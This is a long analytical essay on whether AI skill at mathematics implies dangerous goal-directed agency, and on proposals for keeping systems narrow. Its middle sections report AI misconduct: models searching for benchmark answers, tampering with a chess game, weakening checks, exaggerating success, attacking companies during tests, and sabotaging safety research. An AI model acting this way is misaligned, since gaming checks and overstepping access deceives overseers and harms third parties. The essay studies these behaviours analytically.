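Nobody outside OpenAI can test the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the best evidence about its other abilities comes from related models that OpenAI has released. One of these, GPT-6 Astra, is very good at theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave it 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, for less than $3 each on average. The researchers had first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

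It can also break into computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that both models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a set-up mistake gave them extra access at the start. But the network was hardened and had no planted weaknesses.

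Forecasting looks less like mathematics, because it involves elections, wars and prices. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Ben Wilson, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots and found a statistical tie. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 a little over a year earlier.

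The models do worse at some things that people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that are simple for humans but that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, including on slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Problems with seeing accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with those than with text. It would be very strange for a mathematician to be unable to read a diagram reliably, but a language model can learn most of mathematics from text.

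AI models are also poor at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had broken into the institute's network, scored below it. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the order of the models means little, but chance is less likely to explain the gap between them and the experts.

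Part of the explanation may be that a computer can check whether a calculation is right, a break-in worked or a forecast about past events was correct, but not whether a research proposal is good. Questions about pictures have right answers too, though, so the models' weakness there probably has more to do with how they process images.

### How the expectations of 2021 have fared

AI has made the dramatic progress in mathematics that Ngo asked about, without killing everyone. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he expected theorem provers to become dangerous only at a higher level of ability than most other systems. He didn't specify that level, so nobody can say whether the systems of 2026 have reached it.

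AlphaProof's success partly supported Yudkowsky's concession that a prover would be easier to build if it was not an agent. But the systems that solved the famous open problems were mostly general models working as agents with tools. A narrow prover might have solved them too with as much investment, but companies have strong commercial reasons to invest in general models.

These systems had learned about a vast range of subjects before they proved anything important, so they don't match Ngo's idea of an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps nothing else. His prediction that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems while it was still a long way from matching people in general has held up better. Models that can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't reliably read a picture fit this well, although "a long way" now looks doubtful.

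Soares had thought that good versions of theorem proving were very close to AGI. That could still prove right, since the results are only weeks or months old. Yudkowsky's view that AI would reach the frontier of mathematics before it could develop its own nanotechnology is holding up. None of these results tests his doubt about simply making GPT-3 bigger.

Hardly anyone expected these results so soon. In October 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, suggested that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in 2035. Superforecasters, who have excellent prediction records, had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Early in 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had told Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could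 stay uneven for a long time. He may still be right, but the areas in which AI is strong have grown very quickly.

### What mathematics implies about everything else

In 2023 Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win gold at the olympiad would be AGI, given how much creativity the problems seem to need. Sanderson answered that winning gold would be one more benchmark, and in 2026 Patel called that answer wise and correct. Sanderson's reasons were that contestants can train for much of the olympiad, and that AI's abilities are very uneven, with mathematics one of its particular strengths.

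Patel then asked whether AI could solve a Millennium problem and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Sanderson thought it depended on the solution. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come from noticing a connection between two fields that people had studied separately. Language models should be good at this because they know so many fields, but Sanderson considered it totally different from white-collar work. When people find AI hard to use as an editor, for example, it isn't because the AI has failed to connect two subjects. A proof might instead need a whole new body of theory, as Fermat's Last Theorem did. That would take the ability to come up with the right new ideas, which Sanderson did not think the models had shown.

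Alpöge's account sounds more like the first possibility. He set out to combine two existing ideas, and he describes the argument as bringing number theory together. If so, by Sanderson's reasoning, the proof is only weak evidence that AI can take over office work. But it is too early to be confident, because the proof contains a huge amount of mathematics that nobody has yet absorbed.

Yudkowsky takes the proof much more seriously. He described the Riemann hypothesis as the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that "you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. Understanding AI considers this possible, but also thinks AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

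Patel has moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published a week before the Riemann announcement, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason.

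The researcher Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published a week after the proof, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself to beyond any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040. Much of this disagreement is about whether AI research resembles mathematics. Some AI research does, since a programmer can measure at once whether a change makes a model run faster. But researchers also have to decide which ideas deserve months of work and expensive computing time, and the results of *TASTE* suggest that the models are still bad at making those decisions.

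## What a strong reasoner needs in order to pursue real-world goals

A system that can prove hard theorems still needs several other things to pursue real-world goals, and it could have some of them without the others.

| What the system needs | Does training on mathematics supply it? | Do today's AI agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the world that includes the system itself | No, unless the training data describes the world | Mostly, from text |
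| An objective about the world | Only the general form of one | Yes, while they work on a task |
| Coherence over long periods | Partly | For hours or days, mainly on well-defined tasks |
| Channels through which to act | No | Yes, wherever people have connected them |
| A search that considers means outside the task | The search, but not the outside means | Sometimes |

### A model of the world with the system in it

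A planner that does not model itself might work out how to deliver a parcel by Friday, but it would overlook the chance that someone switches it off on Wednesday. To account for that, it would have to represent the computers it runs on and the people who control them.

In the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo thought that an AI could solve scientific problems with very little self-awareness, such as knowing that it is an AI and that people are training it. Nearly every organism has something like a self-model built deeply into it, but Ngo thought an AI was very unlikely to develop one without strong pressure from training. He said much the same about long-term memory. If developers trained an AI to answer questions, with little contact with the physical world, it would lack many of the traits that real-world goals require, because those traits would have helped it little in training.

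Yudkowsky replied that whether science requires a self-model is only part of the problem. Even if it doesn't, he argued, developers might build a system so close to modelling itself that it could easily acquire the ability by accident, especially if the ability helped even slightly with the task.

How close a system is to modelling its own situation depends on what it already represents. Unlike a prover trained only on formal mathematics, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about computers, AI companies and how developers test their models. It only has to connect this information to itself, and developers usually help by telling the model its name and who made it.

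Training also rewards this kind of knowledge more than Ngo expected. When a program marks an agent's work, the agent can score better by learning about the program. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave the model o3 conflicts between what people had asked for and what the grading program rewarded. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewarded. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers. It recovered them in two of the documented runs and failed in sixteen.

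### An objective about the world

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, give a formal way to tell a goal about outcomes from a rule about behaviour. It uses mutual information (MI), which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A goal is about outcomes if:

MI(earlier actions; whether the goal was achieved | later state of the world) ≤ ε

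The vertical line means "given that we already know", and ε is a number close to zero. Suppose the goal is for a parcel to be in Leeds on Friday. Once we know where the parcel is on Friday, knowing whether it went by road or rail doesn't help us judge whether the goal was met. The reverse is true of a rule such as "never send parcels by air". Once we know how the parcel travelled, knowing where it is on Friday doesn't help us judge whether the sender kept the rule. Many tasks combine a goal with rules, as chess combines the aim of checkmate with a list of legal moves.

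A system proving a theorem is also pursuing an outcome, but that outcome is a state of the proof assistant Lean in which nothing remains to be proved. Training on mathematics can therefore teach a system to pursue outcomes without giving it any goals about the real world.

A user who asks an agent to repair a website or book a flight gives it an objective about the world, which normally ends with the task. It is much harder to find out whether an agent also has an objective that lasts from one task to the next.

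### Coherence over weeks

Ngo's imaginary AI scientist lost track of what it was doing after a week or a month. The closest thing to a regular test of this is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives METR's estimates for two later models: 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. That is about 19 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in little more than a year.

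These estimates are very rough. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving few that could be used to find its limit. Cheating also makes measurement harder. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way, and that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

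The 16 hours are how long the task would take a person. A model may finish it much faster, so the figure doesn't show that the model stayed coherent for 16 hours. Some more direct evidence comes from Rodriguez, who recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic saying in late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours to build a complete messaging app.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by 2026 the horizon on METR's chart was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to 160, about a working month, in about 13 months.

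But a 50% success rate would be too low for most month-long projects. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart covers only software development. If a project has ten stages of 16 hours each, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each stage has about a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. With a 95% chance for each stage, it has about a 60% chance. These figures are too low for an agent that can notice a failed stage and repeat it, but failures are hard to notice without a quick test.

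The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending an AI's time horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a much bigger improvement than extending it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

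Real work seems to be harder than METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data of this kind, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He seems right about the level of performance, since success rates were still below half on tasks far shorter than 16 hours, but success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks almost tripled in seven months.

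METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

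Ngo was right that skill at short-term reasoning does not automatically bring coherence over longer tasks. GPT-3.5 could write a sensible paragraph on almost anything, but METR puts its time horizon at about 30 seconds. Agents that can finish long jobs are worth a lot of money, so developers have trained later models to stay coherent for longer. Some of the memory this requires can be stored outside the network. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that limiting how far back a system can look may fail if the data it still sees carries traces of earlier events. Agents now leave such traces on purpose, in notes they write to files and read later.

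Mathematics gives a system some practice at staying on course, because a long proof has many subgoals to keep track of. But the proof assistant Lean displays what remains to be proved after every step, and no program can show what remains to be done at each step of a month's office work.

### Channels through which to act

Learning mathematics, however much, gives a system no new way to affect the world until someone connects it to something. Yudkowsky told Ngo that every AI output has effects in the world. A reader of the conversation replied that this is also true of an AI playing Pac-Man, yet the best possible way to play Pac-Man harms nobody. The important change comes when a system starts to reason about people as well.

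Agents built on language models can already run programs, search the web and send messages, but they don't necessarily do these things well. The Center for AI Safety tests agents on the kind of work people sell on freelance websites. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of these jobs successfully a year earlier, and that the best agents now produce passable work about a fifth of the time.

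### Outcome pumps and consequentialists

Another reader of the 2021 conversation asked what Yudkowsky meant by a consequentialist, and suggested separating two ideas. An outcome pump, much like Flint's optimising systems, is anything that reliably brings about a certain outcome. A consequentialist predicts the results of possible actions, scores them and chooses accordingly. Watching what a system does can show that it is an outcome pump, but finding out whether it is a consequentialist may require examining its internal workings or how it came about.

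A chess program can play some endgames perfectly without predicting anything during play. Programmers have computed tables that give the best move in every position with only a few pieces left, and a program that looks up its moves in such a table will win every one of those positions that can be won. Another program could play the same moves by searching ahead. If someone changed a rule, for example by letting pawns move backwards, the table would become useless, but the searching program would only need to be given the new rule.

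Any competent consequentialist is an outcome pump. The reader took Yudkowsky and his colleagues to believe also that any outcome pump must be a consequentialist. Fires and black holes are counterexamples, since they reliably produce certain outcomes without predicting anything. The claim is more plausible if limited to systems that can handle many kinds of obstacles or switch to a new target.

Yudkowsky answered that people should set consequentialists aside and think about powerful outcome pumps first: "Understand the work before understanding the engines". The reader suspected that physics had developed in the opposite order, and that the modern concept of work came from thinking about particular engines. Both approaches are useful. If a system has already caused harm, its behaviour is enough to show that it is dangerous. But knowing whether it is searching or looking things up helps a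 great deal in predicting what it will do in an untested situation.

### Whether hard tasks require planning

Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI able to do hard enough tasks will be approximately consequentialist. They don't count every task that people find difficult as hard. A hard task, in their sense, has four properties:

- There are a huge number of possible series of actions, and very few of them succeed.
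- People can describe success only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps.
- The AI has to do things that it did not do in training.
- The obstacles are varied enough to demand a wide range of skills.

Their main example is curing cancer. Following an exact cake recipe does not qualify, but being told only to produce a cake and having to work out how is a step in that direction.

Nobody can list all the obstacles to a cure for cancer in advance, so an AI cannot have memorised a response to each one. It has to work out responses as the obstacles appear, so it needs some way to recognise the actions that lead to success. Working them out this way also saves computation, because many possible obstacles never arise. Barnett and Gillen think that if an AI has overcome a hundred obstacles on the way to a goal, we should expect it to overcome the next one of roughly the same kind.

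Barnett and Gillen limit this claim to how best to describe the AI's behaviour, and the description only has to be approximately right. An AI may cope with some surprises and not others, just as a walking robot may recover from a gentle push but not from a fall. The AI may also follow constraints, so the argument doesn't imply that it will use any means necessary. Barnett and Gillen accept that AI can do some useful work, such as writing fairly simple code, without being capable of hard tasks. They thought GPT-4 could appear to be a consequentialist on tasks similar to those it was trained on, but often not when it met new obstacles.

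*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a system made up of an enormous number of "if X, then Y" rules, such as one for which way to move when it is in the hallway. With the right rules, it could reliably tidy a house. But it would not look for new ways to make the house tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent.

Grace calls this a weak pseudo-agent. A pseudo-agent pushes towards a goal but does not always do whatever would maximise a fixed utility function. Perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computation, so every real system with goals, including every human, is a pseudo-agent at best. Thermostats are at the weak end of the range, while a system near the strong end might pay for research or build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

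How well a set of rules can handle a project depends on how the project's obstacles are related. Suppose a project has 30 stages, and any one of ten obstacles can come up at each. If the right response depends only on the current obstacle, 300 rules are enough. If it depends on every obstacle so far, the last stage alone needs 10³⁰ rules, one for each possible sequence. A robot tidying a house can mostly deal with one obstacle at a time, but in research, what to try next usually depends on a long series of earlier results. Barnett and Gillen therefore seem to be right about large research projects, while Grace's rule-based system could do many of the more routine jobs that people want AI to do.

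Grace also doubts that companies will want AI at the strong end of the range. If small mistakes in a maximiser's goal lead to terrible results, customers have a reason to choose something less single-minded. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules predictably to staff who try to help the company in unexpected ways.

An inconsistent AI could fix the inconsistencies it notices without becoming the maximiser that some people expect. In Grace's example, an entity prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value oranges and pears equally. Its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that most such repairs would help, but doesn't think anyone has shown that they produce a sensible utility function.

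The mathematics of 2026 is a partial test of Barnett and Gillen's argument. One of their examples of a very large project is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and proving the Riemann hypothesis was comparably difficult. Claude made dozens of advances that nobody had mapped out for it, so it makes sense to describe it as working towards an outcome, but that outcome was a proof. The argument gives a good reason to think that a system must plan to do hard tasks, but it doesn't establish what the system plans for. To conclude that such systems will pursue harmful goals, Barnett and Gillen rely on a further argument that training on behaviour specifies goals very imprecisely, because many different goals fit the same behaviour.

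### Winning by means outside the task

A chess engine searches only legal moves, so making it stronger will not lead it to interfere with its opponent's software. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language models to win against a chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some of the reasoning models tampered with the game without anyone suggesting it. Older models did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

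The language models were far weaker than the engine at chess, but they considered ways of winning that the engine cannot. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of taking the opponent's queen off the board by hand.

Reward hacking is older than language models. In an early example that Rogero mentions, a boat in a video game went round in circles collecting power-ups because that scored better than finishing the race. Simple systems found such tricks more or less by accident, and training then reinforced them. Recent agents often write out what they are going to do and why. In a 2026 study by Kunvar Thaman, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. This is some evidence that these agents predict and compare the results of their actions, and are not just outcome pumps.

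Agents also respond to obstacles much as Barnett and Gillen would expect. When developers block one way of finding leaked answers, agents often try another. CAISI, the centre for testing AI at the US standards agency NIST, searched records of its past tests and found that some agents had solved tasks using information the tests' designers hadn't meant to provide.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. At the high end were Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%.

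Even the low rates can lead to a lot of cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents come across many opportunities to cheat each day. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities, and each is independent of the others, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is more than 98%.

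Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model, at 11%, and the next lowest was 39%, according to IT Brew. Mantas Mazeika, who helped develop the benchmark, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. But in a 2025 METR test, a model cheated in 80% of its attempts both with and without a request not to cheat. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

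The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero describes two comparisons in which they generally did, with some exceptions, and another that found the opposite. Cheating also happens outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real programming sessions and found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection included a severe case.

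In July 2026, OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently while trying to cheat on their tests. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September another agent took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing.

In all these cases, what people meant by the task determines what counts as outside it. A program that checks only the final result will reward tampering as much as honest work, just as Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

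### A set task or a goal of its own

These cases can all be read as showing only that models will use a wide range of means to reach a goal they were given. Researchers asked the chess-playing models to win, and the models tampered with the game to do so. The agents that searched for answers were trying to do well on a test someone had given them. Similarly, a pupil who breaks into the school office to copy an exam paper wants a better mark and has no plan to take over the school. The large differences between models also suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them and isn't an inevitable result of strong reasoning.

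If this reading is correct, some dangers are less likely. An agent whose objective ends with its task has no reason to hide its abilities while waiting for a later opportunity, or to help copies of itself that are working on something else. A takeover like the one Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed would require a longer-lasting objective, or a task so large that taking over would help complete it.

For other harms, the difference hardly matters. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, but that made the company no better off. People will also give agents bigger tasks than tests. Grace, describing an argument she goes on to criticise, imagines an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a while, then gather enough influence to raise revenue in ways that plainly harm society, without ever needing a goal other than the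 one people gave it.

There is also some evidence that learning to cheat on some tasks changes how models behave on others. Rogero describes research that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which models that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, though researchers don't understand very well why.

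This result is harder to explain as models using a wide range of means to get a high score, because sabotaging safety research doesn't improve a score on a programming exercise. But it doesn't show that the models had a stable goal of their own, since they may have picked up a general tendency to misbehave without aiming at a particular outcome. An agent that accepted lower scores on many unrelated tasks to bring about the same outcome each time would be much stronger evidence of such a goal.

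## Ways to keep a capable system narrow

A strong reasoner should be much less dangerous if it lacks something it would need to pursue goals in the world, so researchers have looked for ways to build systems with such a gap. Some proposals limit what a system does with its answers, while others limit the tasks it takes on or what it learns. Politicians have also begun to propose laws about which systems people may build.

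### Advice without action

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised the research group Yudkowsky had co-founded for ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, wrote that both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another.

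A tool in this sense need not be narrow. Karnofsky was imagining an AI that could answer questions in almost any field but left people to act on the answers. He thought people should picture advanced AI like this by default, since nearly all the software he knew of either worked this way or easily could. Programmers can leave out the action whenever they can separate it from the calculation.

One objection was that a tool might have to act to gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what else to collect. Another objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good answer to the institute, but in giving it he accepted that tools alone would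 not remove the danger.

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) disputed the claim about software. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a car changes the fuel mix without the driver's. People notice the programs that prompt them for input, but human advice is usually too slow or adds too little to be worth having.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the phrase "just make suggestions" leaves out most of what the system has to do. It has to understand what the user wants, predict the effects of actions, find a good plan without checking every possible one, and explain it. The explanation may be the hardest part. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If designers reward explanations for their effect on the user, the system's choice of words becomes a way to influence the world. In an example Yudkowsky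 borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient gives up and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Google Maps avoids this problem because a fixed program draws the map the same way for every route. In a language model, the same trained network produces both the answer and its wording, and developers often train it on people's ratings of what it wrote. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies better to the systems of 2026 than to the ones Karnofsky had in mind.

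In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will outperform tools. Part of the reason is economic. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one. The approvals alone take almost 17 hours, whereas an agent that needs a second per step finishes in about 17 minutes. Gwern also argued that agents will be better at thinking, because a system can learn more if it chooses which data to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up.

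The second reason seems weaker as an argument about danger. AlphaProof's choice of which branch of a proof to explore is the kind Gwern describes, but it affects only computing time. The economic reason has held up very well. Chatbots were fairly close to Karnofsky's tools, with far more general ability than many people had expected from systems with so little agency. Companies then connected the same models to code, browsers and email. Requiring human approval for only the risky steps would recover most of the speed. If ten of the 1,000 steps need approval, the job takes about 27 minutes, but a person or another system has to identify those ten correctly.

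### Bengio's Scientist AI

A system that only gives advice might still prefer some outcomes to others and choose its advice accordingly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore want to remove the system's preferences as well as its actions. They describe agency as having three components, each a matter of degree: the actions available to a system, its intelligence, and its goal-directedness, meaning that it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only give explanations and probabilities.

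By this definition, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs is not goal-directed if its training only rewards accurate probabilities, but it does have a preference if its developers make one class count double. A language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals of its own, but a prompt that describes a goal can make it write what someone with that goal would write.

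*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that would start by changing the data. If a website claims that a drug is safe, the data records only that the website made the claim. Whether the drug is safe becomes a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability. A document in which somebody schemes is then evidence about that person rather than an example to imitate.

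The second step restricts the training signal. The system learns from a fixed collection of data, and nothing that happens after people read its predictions can affect its score. This also rules out choosing between saved versions of the system based on how they performed in use. The system can still predict the effects of its own answers, such as an election forecast changing how people vote, but training doesn't reward it for causing one effect rather than another.

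Another component generates explanations for the predictor to evaluate. For an unproved conjecture, it might generate a sketch of a proof. The predictor would then estimate the probability of each statement in the sketch, and might assign the conjecture a higher probability than it did at first.

So far the best evidence for the design is a mathematical argument, which concludes that:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

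To find *R*, we group all the predictors that training could start from by their score on the training objective, and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share by. If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If *C* is a trillion, the limit is 1, which any probability meets.

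The inequality is simple algebra, so almost everything depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. If harm requires 20 such errors, and each independently has a 1% chance, the probability of all 20 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause, and if one flaw could produce all 20, the probability might be close to 1%. For *C*, they argue that nothing in training directly favours dangerous predictors, though training might still favour them by accident. These premises seem plausible but far from certain, and only experiments are likely to settle them.

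The paper has other gaps, most of which it acknowledges. It states what relabelling the data must achieve but does not provide an algorithm. A network might also contain knowledge it can't put into words, which would not show up in its explanations. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and it doesn't show that an agent built on the predictor would be safe.

That last omission matters because someone could turn the predictor into an agent by having another program carry out its answers, as with the paperclip system in Yudkowsky's example. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail in 2025, in which the predictor also estimates whether answering would cause harm. The system compares the odds of harm if it answers with the odds if it doesn't, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. For instance, an answer that raised the chance of harm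 from 0.1% to 1% would multiply the odds by about ten. A guardrail can also check the actions of other companies' agents, but it has to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and it works only for people who choose or are required to run it.

Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the two governments have since added 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing power. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

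The interviewer Rob Wiblin thinks the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI was that the world wants agents and Scientist AI is not one. Bengio now believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction, so this is not yet an established result. Even the leading project to build a non-agent is looking for a way to offer an agent, which shows how strong the pressure Gwern described is. Critics also worry that the leading companies are moving so fast that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter.

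### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general ability could come from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. Drexler objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own ends, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. To design a bridge, one service might propose shapes, another calculate the stresses and a third estimate the cost, each stopping when it delivered its result. Developing new services would also be a service, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything without containing a system whose own goals covered everything. Drexler allowed for agents as one kind of product among many.

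The services have to pass work to each other, which is a disadvantage. If a job goes through 20 services and something essential gets lost in 2% of handovers, about a third of jobs will go wrong. A single general system can keep all the information about a job in one place. It may also be cheaper, because it can use the same methods for many tasks, as we would expect from the shared-machinery argument.

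The market has mostly developed as this objection suggests. In 2019 it was reasonable to expect separate programs for translation, coding and customer service. Companies now sell these services separately, but the same few models often power them. Drexler's approach can still work, because a general model can do a bounded job if its operator gives it a fixed budget, a deadline and access to only the files it needs.

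The limits would then be in the set-up, not in the model's ability. The models in Palisade's chess test also had a bounded task, but their access to the computer let them go outside it. Bounded tasks therefore help much more if the system's permissions are bounded too, so a large project that needs broad permissions will lose much of the protection.

One approach is to restrict a system to answering mathematical questions. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay argued that general question-answering systems combine too many kinds of component for rigorous analysis. They suggested starting with computer algebra systems, the programs that simplify formulas and solve equations, as primitive oracles for one domain. These programs can make mistakes, such as simplifying √(*x*²) to *x*, which is wrong for negative numbers, since √((−3)²) is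 3. Connecting such a program to a theorem prover would force it to state the condition that *x* is not negative, and to prove each step.

This has an advantage over most ways of restricting a task, because a proof checker can verify an answer regardless of who or what produced it. Even an untrusted general model could do the work, with people accepting only the results that pass. Lean's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that the checker needs protecting too. Yudkowsky objects that proofs may not be what people most need from AI. Still, formal methods can check software and some engineering designs, so a mathematical oracle could be useful well beyond mathematics, but only for questions that people can state precisely.

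### Removing knowledge

A developer can also try to keep a model ignorant of a subject, most directly by deleting text about it before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They used a series of filters to remove documents about the dangerous parts of biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

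They then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times better than existing methods applied after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it into the prompt or a search tool retrieved it.

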